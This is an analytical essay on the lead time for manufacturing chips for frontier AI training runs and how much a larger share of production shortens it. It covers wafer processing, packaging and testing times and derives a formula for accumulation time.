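# How long it takes to make the chips for a frontier AI training run, and how far giving such runs a larger share of production shortens the wait

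## The estimate and what it claims

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers run these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, partly for frontier training runs, which train a model with about as much computation as the largest models of its time. After engineers finish designing a better chip, developers cannot use it for a frontier training run until factories have made enough copies. The length of that wait matters for forecasts of AI progress, most of all those in which AI systems take over chip design.

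Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a rough estimate of the wait in a single footnote (note 9) of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published in March 2025 by the Oxford research institute Forethought. They write that a new chip design can begin printing (being manufactured on silicon wafers) within weeks, and that printing as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. They add that the chips for frontier training runs could be ready sooner if a larger proportion of AI chips went to those runs.

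### Who makes an AI chip

Several companies share the work. Nvidia designs its chips and has outside factories, called foundries, manufacture them, a strategy known as "fabless" (Henry Fund, 2025). TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's AI chips and also manufactures for Google, AMD and other designers. It builds the circuits on each wafer layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to project the pattern for the finest layers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that do this.

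A finished wafer holds dozens of large processor dies, each of which needs very fast memory right beside it to become an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks. Advanced packaging then joins the stacks and the processor dies in one module. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Wafers, memory and packaging come from separate production lines, each with its own capacity, so extra wafers yield no extra AI chips when packaging or memory is short. After packaging and testing, other firms build the modules into servers and install them in data centres.

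NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists its buyers as cloud providers, hyperscalers (the operators of the very largest data centres), AI model makers, enterprises, startups and "sovereigns", meaning national governments. Many AI developers rent chips from a cloud company and own few themselves. No single party therefore sets the share of chips that goes to frontier training, which results from many separate decisions about whom to sell to, whom to rent to and what to run.

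### Why the authors needed a figure for chips

The paper is about the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could start a rapid series of improvements. Davidson and colleagues divide this process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and existing factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips.

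How suddenly any of this could happen depends partly on how long each loop takes. Davidson and colleagues compare the main delay in each. Training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, though improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. Bringing new technology into the factories and printing a stock of new chips takes "many months", and they attach footnote 9 to this phrase. Building new factories takes years.

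From these delays, and the expectation that AI will automate software work first, the paper concludes that the software loop would probably run ahead of the others. Even if AI automated chip research and software research on the same day, software could account for the vast majority of progress at first. That order would hold whether the delay for chips were eight months or eighteen. The length of the delay matters more if software improvements run out early and further acceleration has to come from better hardware, which might start to contribute after four months or after fourteen. The paper gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, if no human constraint such as regulation holds it back. It also estimates that better chips could eventually raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) about a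 millionfold.

The three-month figure for software could also rise. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029, when runs last about nine months, because beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with improved hardware and algorithms. Nine-month runs would bring the software delay much closer to the 12 months in the footnote. They would also lengthen the chip loop whenever new chips have to train a new model before they are useful. Davidson and colleagues note that this step is not always needed, since better chips also help by running existing models on more computing power.

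The delay also matters for a more theoretical reason. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that earlier models neglected what he calls "generation time", the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. His main result is that capability cannot grow towards a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level by some date, unless the generation time falls quickly towards zero. If the generation time has a floor, progress could still become very fast, but there would be no such asymptote. The loops he considers take anywhere from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around itself, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography. He also mentions practical limits on how quickly a new generation of faster chips can be produced, especially when it requires a novel method.

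Ord warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. The 12 months in footnote 9 is a doubling time, the time it takes for the number of AI chips to double. The first chips of a new design come out well before that, and how many of them a developer needs to build a better AI system is a separate question.

### The three claims in footnote 9

The paper gives no source or calculation for its claim that new designs can begin printing within weeks. An appendix explains that the improvements it has in mind are in chip design, such as Nvidia's, which has a much faster turnaround than ASML's research because factories can often start printing a new design "without delay". With a better EUV machine, ASML must first build it and a chipmaker must integrate it into a factory before any printing begins. New designs are faster to introduce because a foundry prints many customers' designs with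 the same equipment, and a new design mainly requires a new set of masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern.

The chip technology loop contains both quick and slow improvements, and the "weeks" apply only to a new design for a manufacturing process that already works. The authors expect anyone in a hurry to make the quick improvements first and turn to the slower ones later. The word "often" in the appendix is a fair hedge, since some designs depend on a new process or a new kind of packaging. The claim covers when printing begins and gives no date for the first usable chip.

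The 12-month figure is inferred from Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had doubled about every 12 months in recent years. If revenue is a fair proxy for the number of AI chips, that number also doubles every 12 months. A stock that doubles in a year must gain as many chips in that year as it held at the start. Suppose factories made 1 million chips one year, then 2 million, 4 million and 8 million in the next three, after a long history of the same doubling. The 8 million made in the last year equal the total from all the years before it (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, in millions). Revenue has continued to grow at about this pace since the estimate was made. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier, a doubling time of a little under 11 months.

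The arithmetic is sound, but the inference depends on several assumptions. The average price of a chip must hold steady, because if it rises, revenue doubles faster than the number of chips. Growth must also have been steady for some years. After a sudden jump in output from a low base, a single year's production could exceed the whole earlier stock, and matching that stock would take less time than revenue takes to double. The calculation also counts every new AI chip, whatever its design. The new design alone could match the stock in 12 months only if it took over all production at once, but in practice output of a new chip climbs gradually (the industry calls this the ramp) while older models stay on sale.

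The estimate counts chips without considering their performance, an omission that works in the opposite direction. If the new chip is twice as fast as the average chip in the stock, half as many supply the same computing power, so matching the stock's computing power takes less time than matching its number of chips. The paper calls its estimate rough, which seems right. It also says the delays should shrink once AI speeds up technological progress, so the 12-month figure reflects conditions in early 2025 and is not a permanent limit.

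The remaining claim is that making the chips for frontier training runs could take less than 12 months if those runs received a larger share of AI chips. The paper gives no number for this claim and does not specify how many chips a frontier run needs. The claim is most naturally read as assuming that the runs need as many new chips as they use now. Suppose there are 10 million chips, frontier runs use 1 million of them, and factories take 12 months to make another 10 million. If frontier runs get 10% of the new chips, they will take the full 12 months to receive 1 million. If they get 20%, they will have 1 million once factories have made 5 million, which takes well under 12 months.

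### Lead time and its parts

The lead time runs from tape-out, when the finished chip design goes to the factory, until enough chips exist for a frontier training run. "Begin printing" and "print as many chips as the existing stock" are two points within that period. The lead time has the following parts.

| Part of the lead time | Begins when | Ends when | Figure in footnote 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
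| Start delay | The designer hands over the finished design (tape-out) | The first wafer enters production | Within weeks |
| Pipeline time | The first wafer enters production | The first finished, tested chips come out | None |
| Accumulation time | The first finished, tested chips come out | Enough chips have come out for a frontier training run | About 12 months to match the whole stock; possibly less for frontier runs |

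The most important thing about the footnote is the gap in the middle row. A wafer spends months in the factory and then has to be packaged and tested, and no chips of the new design are available until then. The footnote goes straight from the start of printing to the 12 months of accumulation, so the sum of its figures leaves out those months.

It also limits what a larger share can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the start delay and the pipeline time together come to six months. A developer with a claim on every new chip in the world would still wait six months for the first one. A larger share helps only after that, by letting the developer accumulate finished chips faster.

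After chips leave the factory, they still need servers, power and a building. The lead time excludes this installation because it faces different obstacles. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips to a training run already under way. Where that works, the run can start before the accumulation time is over.

### What "reallocation" can mean

Giving frontier training a larger share of chips can mean any of three things, and each affects the wait differently.

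A company can enlarge a training run without waiting for new chips by reassigning chips it already has. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that AI companies use some of their computing power to serve users and much of the rest to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. The final training run takes only a minority of the computing power used for research and development, so a company has a good deal it could reassign. But these chips are of existing designs, so reassigning them doesn't provide the benefits of a new design.

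The industry can also move factory capacity from other products to AI chips, which raises the total output of AI chips and so shortens the doubling time itself. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and argues that chip factories can easily switch to new designs. "Easily" is probably too strong for the whole supply chain. Graphics cards for games generally don't use high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS packaging, so chipmakers that move wafer capacity from these cards to AI chips still have to secure both.

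Sellers and buyers can instead assign more of the newly made AI chips to frontier training, with total output unchanged. Footnote 9 is about this kind of reallocation. It concerns how long it takes to print the chips for frontier runs, which rules out existing chips, and it takes the 12-month doubling time as given, so the reallocation doesn't change factory capacity. It changes the output share, which is the fraction of newly made AI chips that goes to frontier training runs. The stock share is the fraction of all existing AI chips that those runs use. Reallocation here means raising the output share above the stock share, and every chip it adds to frontier training is a new chip that some other user would have had.

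## Calculating how much a larger share helps

A little algebra shows how far a larger share of production can bring the wait for frontier runs below 12 months. When output doubles every year, each year's output roughly equals everything made before it, which is also the basis for the footnote's figure. If factories make 1, 2, 4 and 8 million chips in their first four years, 15 million in all, they make 16 million in the fifth.

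Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, describes the same pattern in oil. President Carter said in 1977 that in the 1950s, and again in the 1960s, people had used more oil than in all earlier history. Bartlett points out that this follows from growth of 7% a year, which doubles consumption every ten years.

### The formula

Davidson and colleagues give no equation, so the one below is an original derivation from the assumptions behind their estimate. It assumes that the chip stock grows exponentially at a steady rate, that all new output is of the new design from the first day, that nobody retires old chips, and that frontier runs need as many new chips as they use now.

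Let S be the chip stock on the day when the first finished chips of the new design come out, and let D be the doubling time. After t months the stock has grown to S × 2^(t/D). Subtracting the S chips that existed at the start leaves the new ones:

new chips after t months = S × (2^(t/D) − 1)

Frontier runs receive a fraction a of these, the output share. They need s × S chips, where s is the stock share. The accumulation time T ends when what they have received equals what they need:

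a × S × (2^(T/D) − 1) = s × S

S appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by a and adding 1 gives

2^(T/D) = 1 + s/a

The right-hand side is the factor by which the world's chip stock has to grow before frontier runs have their chips. A base-2 logarithm converts a growth factor into a number of doublings, and each doubling takes D months, so

T = D × log₂(1 + s/a)

The formula requires only the doubling time and the ratio of the two shares, not the number of AI chips that exist. Bartlett has already derived the same expression for the time until a resource runs out when consumption grows exponentially. His remaining reserve corresponds to the chips that frontier runs need, and his current rate of consumption corresponds to the rate at which those runs receive new chips.

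### Results for a 12-month doubling time

If frontier runs get the same share of new chips as they have of existing ones, s/a is 1 and the accumulation time is exactly one doubling time, or 12 months, whether that share is 1% or 30%. The 12 months in footnote 9 therefore applies to frontier runs only if their share stays unchanged.

The table shows the effect of raising the output share. Its last column adds the same illustrative six months as before for the start delay and pipeline time combined.

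| Output share (a) | Accumulation time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the stock share | 12.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 2 times the stock share | 7.0 months | 13.0 months |
| 5 times the stock share | 3.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 10 times the stock share | 1.7 months | 7.7 months |
| All new chips, with a stock share of 1% | About 5 days | 6.2 months |

Doubling the share cuts the accumulation time by slightly less than half, because output is still growing. In the first six months, factories make only about 41% as many chips as were in the original stock, and they need another month to reach 50%.

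The gains also shrink quickly. Doubling the share saves five months, but going from five to ten times the stock share saves only one and a half. In the last row, almost all of the lead time is the six-month floor, which no output share can lower. Once accumulation takes only a few weeks, a developer in a hurry would gain far more from a faster factory than from a larger allocation.

### How large the share could become

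The output share cannot exceed 100%, so the possible gain depends on the share frontier runs start with. If they already use 20% of the stock, their share can rise fivefold at most, and the accumulation time cannot fall below 3.2 months. The five-day time in the table is possible only because the runs start from 1%.

The practical ceiling is lower because developers also need chips for inference, which means running finished models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites empirical estimates that the best split of computing power between training and inference is roughly even. If half of all new chips go to inference, frontier runs that start with a 10% share can reach at most 50%, a fivefold increase. Experiments and smaller training runs would lower the ceiling further.

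The formula also works for a single developer if s and a stand for that developer's own shares. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) describes a training run by the leading company, which uses 9% of the world's AI computing power and devotes 40% of that to training, giving a stock share of 3.6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If the company in Dean's scenario obtained 40% of new chips and used half of them for the run, its output share would be 20%. It would have the chips for the run 2.9 months after the first ones came out, or 8.9 months after tape-out if the first chips took the illustrative six months to arrive.

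Such a large jump would be unusual. The ratio of the two shares can be calculated from growth rates, and recent rates imply a smaller ratio. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI therefore added about three units of computing power for each one it started with, while the world added two. This means OpenAI's share of the additions was about 1.5 times its share of the existing stock. With a 12-month doubling time, a ratio of 1.5 gives an accumulation time of 8.8 months. OpenAI's growth rate covers all its uses of chips, and it could raise the ratio for training by cutting back on other uses. Still, the ratio for one of the industry's fastest-growing buyers was closer to the smallest in the table than to the largest.

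### Changing the assumptions

None of the assumptions behind the formula holds exactly, so the table below gives the accumulation time in months under different ones. The first row repeats the basic case. All rows except the second use a 12-month doubling time or the output that goes with it.

| Case | a = s | a = 2s | a = 5s | a = 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
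| Stock doubles every 9 months | 9.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Output stays at its starting level | 17.3 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| New chip is 2.5 times as fast | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Run needs 5 times as many chips | 31.0 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Run needs 5 times the computing power, new chip is 2.5 times as fast | 19.0 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Output climbs over 6 months, then stays constant | 15.0 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

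**Growth.** The accumulation time is proportional to the doubling time, D. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which would cut every wait by a quarter. If output stopped growing, factories would keep adding about 5.8% of the original stock each month and would need 17.3 months to match it. Growth matters much less to a developer with a large share, whose chips arrive before output rises much. With a share of production ten times the stock share, the wait is about 1.7 months with or without growth.

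**Retirements.** To double the stock when owners scrap old chips, factories must also replace the scrapped ones, which takes more output than the formula assumes. The effect is small because recent production makes up so much of the stock. If every chip lasts exactly four years, the stock in the opening example is still 15 million chips and the next year's output is still 16 million. With continuous growth, retirements cut the time needed to match the stock from 12 months to about 11.5. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in Nvidia's chips, where older generations tend to contribute less than half of the total computing power about four years after they are introduced.

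**Old designs still in production.** Suppose half of the factories' output is still the old design. If frontier runs can take all their chips from the new half, the formula holds as long as their share of total output is no more than 50%. If they have to take old and new chips in the same proportion as everyone else, they would need longer to collect enough new chips: 19 months at an unchanged share. For a chip that has just launched, priority on the new design may matter as much as a larger share of total output.

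The basic case compares the new chips with the stock on the day the first of them come out. A planner might instead want to match what frontier runs were using at tape-out, six months earlier. The stock grows by about 41% in those six months, so the older target is easier to reach. If the share of production stays the same, the accumulation time falls from 12 months to 9.3 and the lead time from 18 months to 15.3. This would help a developer who is content to repeat a run of the old size, but frontier runs usually grow.

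### Faster chips and larger runs

If the new chip is k times as fast as the chips that frontier runs use now, the runs need only 1/k as many, so the ratio s/a in the formula becomes s/(ka). Doubling the speed therefore saves as much accumulation time as doubling the share, and it doesn't take chips from other users.

Faster chips are often bigger, so k is easy to overstate. Dean projects that Nvidia's Rubin GPU will have about six times the performance of the H100, the company's leading chip of 2023 and 2024, with about 2.4 times the area of silicon. A factory limited by wafers or packaging would make fewer of the larger chips. At an unchanged share, k = 6 gives an accumulation time of 2.7 months. Adjusting for the smaller number of chips reduces the effective gain to 2.5 and raises the accumulation time to 5.8 months.

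If the formula includes k, D must also be the doubling time for chips rather than for computing power. Dean divides the yearly growth in the world's AI computing power, about 2.25-fold, into a 1.65-fold increase in chip production and a 1.35-fold improvement in efficiency. Production growth alone implies a doubling time of nearly 17 months, while growth in computing power implies about 10. The shorter figure already includes the improvement in chips, so a formula that uses it should omit k.

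Larger runs lengthen the wait. If a run needs m times as many chips as current ones, the ratio becomes ms/a. With m = 5, an unchanged share takes 31 months to supply the chips. Giving the run five times the share only brings the wait back to the footnote's 12 months, because the larger run uses all the extra chips.

A fivefold increase is a realistic example. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If the share stays the same, a fourfold increase in chips would take 28 months and a sixfold increase 34 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that growth in training computation has come mainly from larger supercomputers, so developers cannot expect to avoid needing more hardware just by training for longer. Faster chips supply part of the increase. If the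 run needs five times the computing power and each new chip is 2.5 times as fast, the wait at an unchanged share is 19 months.

These waits would be longer if output were constant. The fivefold run would need 87 months at an unchanged share instead of 31. Bartlett makes the same point about oil. He calculates that with consumption growing 7% a year, raising the remaining US reserve from 93.4 billion barrels to 206.8 billion would extend its life only from 15.6 years to 24.1.

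But 31 months is too long for a developer that wants to keep up. If training computation continued to grow fivefold a year, frontier runs would be about 64 times as large after 31 months, while the chip stock, doubling yearly, would be six times as large. To sustain that growth, frontier training would need a larger share of chips unless better chips or longer runs made up the difference. The trend therefore already includes some shift of chips toward frontier training, and a developer that wants to shorten its wait needs a larger shift than that.

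### What a gradual ramp does

The basic case assumes that the factories produce the new design at full volume from the first day. In a simple model of a ramp, output rises linearly from zero to full volume over R months and then stays constant.

After t months of the ramp, output has reached the fraction t/R of full volume. Cumulative output is the area of the triangle under that line, half the base times the height, which is t²/(2R) months of full output. Suppose that a developer's share is large enough for q months of full output to meet its needs. Setting t²/(2R) equal to q gives

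t = √(2Rq)

This applies as long as the result is below R. For larger needs, the ramp adds half its length to the wait, which becomes q + R/2.

A six-month ramp lengthens the wait with the tenfold share from 1.65 months (the unrounded value of q) to about 4.4 months, more than two and a half times as long. With an unchanged share, the wait rises from 12 months to 15, a much smaller proportional increase. For the developer that takes every new chip and needs only 1% of the stock, the wait rises from five days to about six weeks.

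Extra share also helps less during the ramp. When output is steady, doubling an already large share cuts the accumulation time by about half. During the ramp it cuts the time by only 29%, because so few chips are produced in the earliest weeks. With the illustrative six months added, the lead time is 10.4 months at the tenfold share, compared with 21 at an unchanged share. The tenfold share still halves the wait, but the run could start only 2.7 months later than the 7.7 months calculated without a ramp.

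### Why not move existing chips?

A developer that wants more chips for training might not need to wait for a factory to make them. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total.

Denain and Wu found that even frontier developers use much of their hardware for other work. Companies can also rent hardware from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers could probably also repurpose some inference chips for training without significant effort, though others may be too inflexible.

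For a run of today's size, this objection is correct. The basic case is the time factories take to make as many chips as frontier runs already use, and a developer with enough chips on other work could reassign that many instead of waiting for new ones. It would have to give up some experiments or serve fewer users, but it would not have to wait six or 12 months.

It would still lack the new design's improvement, though it can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If the new chip is 2.5 times as fast, 2.5 times as many old chips provide the same nominal computing power, but they take up more room and need more connections between them.

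Whether to wait for the new chips depends on how long the run would take on the old ones. University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues studied this problem in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and showed that any calculation needing less than 26 months on current hardware finishes earliest if it starts immediately. Longer calculations finish sooner if the researchers wait and buy a faster machine.

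A new chip design increases speed all at once, so the calculation is slightly different. Suppose a run takes N months on existing chips. The same number of new chips, each k times as fast, would take N/k months after a lead time of L months. Waiting for the new chips finishes the run sooner only if N is greater than L × k/(k − 1). For k = 2.5 and a lead time of 18 months, the run would have to be longer than 30 months. Five times the share of output lowers this threshold to about 15 months. If accumulating the chips took no time, the threshold would still be 10 months.

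Frontier runs take about three months, and the projected maximum is about nine. A developer that already has enough chips should therefore start now, even if it could claim every new chip in the world. It can use the new chips for its next run, or add them to the current one when they arrive.

Making new chips also becomes necessary once runs outgrow the chips that developers can reassign from other work. A company that uses 20% of its computing power for its largest run can increase that run fivefold by stopping everything else. That covers one year of growth at the recent rate, and the company can do it only once. If frontier runs could instead draw on all the world's chips, starting from 4% of the stock, they could grow 25-fold, which is two years of growth if factories made no more chips. If the stock doubled every year, growth could continue for about three and a half years, but by then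 most of the chips would be new.

In practice the limit comes sooner, because chips have to work together to train one model. Dean estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024 but only about 100,000 in a single cluster, and thinks the rest were probably too scattered and poorly connected to allow a larger run. A developer can partly get around this by moving experiments and inference to its smaller sites and keeping the largest one for training, but the size of that site then limits the run. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Operators can't keep up that pace by reassigning chips in existing buildings, so runs that need the largest sites still depend on new production.

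## Factory evidence on the time from finished design to finished chip

The calculations above used an illustrative six months for the start delay and pipeline time combined. Factory figures give nearly the same total for a new design on one of TSMC's existing processes. Processing the wafer and packaging the chip take most of that time, and a customer willing to pay can probably cut it by some weeks.

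### Making the masks and the wafer

At tape-out, the designer sends the foundry a file that describes every shape on the chip. The foundry turns this file into masks, one for each layer it has to pattern. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026, host John Collison asked Reiner Pope, who used to work at Google and now runs the AI chip start-up MatX, how long a mask takes. Pope instead estimated the time from tape-out to first chips, which he put at "ballpark four or five months", depending on the process.

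Masks probably account for a few weeks of this. The foundry prints layers from the bottom up, so in principle it can start a wafer once the masks for the lowest layers are ready and make the remaining masks while the wafer is under way.

Each layer then takes a similar series of steps. Machines clean the wafer, add material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, expose the film through the mask, etch away what the pattern leaves unprotected and inspect the result. The wafer then goes back, often to the same machines, for its next layer. In *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 post for the Semiconductor Industry Association, Yinug estimated that a wafer goes through up to 1,400 steps and takes about 12 weeks on average to finish, rising to 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. These figures come from an article on EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers,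 that quotes the post.

Because the work is so repetitive, engineers measure a factory's speed in days per mask layer:

time for a wafer = number of mask layers × days per mask layer

Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2017 that factories average 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that the best take 0.8. Other estimates collected in an EmbeddedRelated article reach 2.8 days, and the article settles on a range of one to two days.

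TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. A wafer would take 65 days at 0.8 days per layer, 122 days (about 17 weeks) at 1.5 days, and 162 days at two days. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* reports that the actual time was about three months in 2021. That is 1.1 days per layer, which is fast by Leachman's standard.

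Equipment also affects the schedule, because it changes how many layers a chip needs. EUV lithography can print in one exposure a pattern that older machines have to split over several. Semiconductor Engineering, the trade publication that interviewed Leachman, estimated that a 5-nanometre chip could need 100 layers without EUV. Reducing that to 81 saves 19 layers, or about four weeks at 1.5 days per layer.

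Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips use a version of the 5-nanometre process. TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process takes longer. In October 2021 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that mass production would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in no revenue until early 2023, because the wafers would take so long to make. SemiAnalysis put the time well above three months without giving an exact figure, so Yinug's 14–20 weeks is a reasonable estimate for these wafers.

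### Testing, packaging and memory

Before a finished wafer can become usable chips, probes must test each die and saws must then cut the wafer apart. Pope said that a die typically has a few defects, which manufacturers can work around in many designs by configuring the die. Epoch AI estimates that testing and dicing take one to four weeks.

CoWoS packaging comes next. TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. It then attaches the interposer to a base called the substrate. A failure at this stage can ruin the memory as well as the dies. Epoch AI assumes that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in total, with a range of six to ten. The electronics trade association ECIA puts final assembly and test at four to eight weeks for chips in general, so Epoch AI's estimate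 places AI chips at the slow end.

Packaging can't begin until the memory arrives. Memory makers can produce it while TSMC is processing the wafers, so it adds no time if the designer orders it early enough.

Final testing takes much longer for recent chips. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, goes through a final test, a burn-in (stress that makes weak chips fail early), another final test and a system-level test, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Packaging testing companies scrambling to meet demand for Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*. Doug Lefever, chief executive of the test-equipment maker Advantest, told the Financial Times that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from the previous generation, Hopper. He said this was because each unit goes through dozens of tests on different machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blackwell GPU reportedly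 takes 3x to 4x longer to test than Hopper*.

In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* repeated the Blackwell figure and added that Rubin, the next generation, could take up to seven times as long to test. Neither article gives the testing time in hours, and the Rubin figure comes from supply-chain reports that Nvidia and TSMC have not confirmed.

Longer tests reduce output more than they delay the first chip. If a Hopper chip occupies a tester for ten minutes and a Rubin chip for 70, the Rubin chip arrives only an hour later, but the tester handles about 20 chips a day instead of 144. The manufacturer then needs seven times as many testers to maintain the same output, and delivery times for chipmaking equipment have reportedly grown to as long as eight months. A shortage of testers would slow the increase in production and lengthen the accumulation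 time.

Other companies then build the chips into servers and racks. This happens after the lead time ends, but it can delay a new design by months. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Plans to Launch GB300 in 2Q25* (March 2025) forecast that Nvidia would launch its GB300 system in the second quarter of 2025 but that rack production would not ramp up until the fourth, because suppliers needed extra time for testing and qualification. Later racks of the same design should not repeat this two-quarter delay.

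### The total, and the claim of "within weeks"

The table adds up the time each step takes, from the first wafer entering production to the first finished chips. The typical time for wafer production is three months, which is SemiAnalysis's figure for the 5-nanometre process, and the range comes from Yinug. The times for the other steps are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Step | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|
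| Wafer processing | 13 weeks | 12–20 weeks |
| Wafer test and dicing | 2.5 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |
| Pipeline time | 23.5 weeks (5.4 months) | 19–34 weeks (4.4–7.8 months) |

A few weeks for masks bring the typical total to about six months. A 3-nanometre wafer that takes 17 weeks adds almost another month.

Reporting on OpenAI's first chip is consistent with this. In February 2025, Tong, Cherney and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, that the company would soon send TSMC its design for a 3-nanometre chip with high-bandwidth memory. The full story, also published by Republic World as *OpenAI Set To Finalise First Custom Chip Design This Year* (2025), said a typical tape-out takes roughly six months to produce a finished chip "unless OpenAI pays substantially more for expedited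 ...". The six-month figure is an industry rule of thumb, not a record of how long OpenAI's chip took.

Pope's figure of four or five months is shorter than the total in the table even though it includes making the masks, probably because he was talking about the first samples. Companies make perhaps a thousand chips for testing before they commit to volume production, and a foundry can rush such a small batch.

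The claim in footnote 9 that a new design can begin printing "within weeks" is plausible for the first wafer entering production, since a few weeks are enough to make the masks. But the first usable chip takes four to six months even when nothing goes wrong, so a forecaster who treats those weeks as the whole delay before new chips start to arrive will be about five months too optimistic.

### What priority can buy

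Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting in queues. The doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) analysed a real wafer factory and found that half of the products spent more than 70% of their time waiting. If a wafer that takes 13 weeks spends 70% of that time waiting, machines work on it for only about four weeks.

A general rule of queues, Little's law, connects this waiting to the factory's output:

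average time in the factory = work in progress ÷ output rate

TSMC designed Fab 18, its first 5-nanometre factory, for about a million wafers a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*. If each wafer takes three months, the factory holds about a quarter of a million unfinished wafers at any time.

Factories tolerate queues because queues keep very expensive machines busy. According to EmbeddedRelated, a factory could easily cut its cycle time to near the minimum by producing less. The simplest textbook queue has one machine, with random arrivals and processing times. If the machine is busy for a fraction u of the time, a job takes on average 1/(1 − u) times as long as the processing alone, which is 3.3 times as long at 70% use and twice as long at 50%. In this model, going from 70% to 50% would shorten a wafer's production time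 from 13 weeks to just under eight, but reduce output by 29%.

That would lengthen the wait for frontier runs with an unchanged share of chips. It would save five weeks of pipeline time, but the lower output would raise the accumulation time in the basic case from 12 months to about 15. At five times the stock share, the two effects roughly cancel. A real factory is much more complicated than one machine, but it has the same trade-off between speed and output.

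Some waiting comes from poor scheduling, and removing it does not reduce output. In the simulated factory of *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one type of ordinary lot (a batch of wafers that travel together) took between two and a little over three times its theoretical minimum time, depending on the scheduling method.

A customer can instead pay for priority lots, which go to the front of each queue. If the factory's output and work in progress stay the same, then by Little's law the average time does too, so any time saved on priority wafers is added to the others. Suppose 5% of wafers get through in 6.5 weeks instead of 13. The other 95% then take 13.3 weeks, a delay of two or three days that their owners may hardly notice. If half of all wafers got through in 6.5 weeks, the rest would take 19.5. In practice, priority wafers would start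 to queue behind one another long before their share reached half, and if every wafer had priority, there would be no time saving.

Whether priority could work for a whole frontier run depends on how many wafers the run needs, and it needs few relative to TSMC's output. A Blackwell chip contains two large processor dies, so if a wafer yields 50 good dies, 100,000 chips need 4,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 576,000 wafers from its 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025, so 4,000 would be 0.7% of that quarter's output. A million chips would need about 7%, and if TSMC spread them over the quarter, rushing them would delay everyone else by three or four days.

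Packaging leaves much less room for a large order. TSMC could package about 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. If each wafer holds 15 finished modules, 100,000 chips would take about a tenth of a month's capacity and a million would take nearly all of it. A rush order for a million chips would displace most other AI chips from the packaging lines, which amounts to giving the run a larger share of output.

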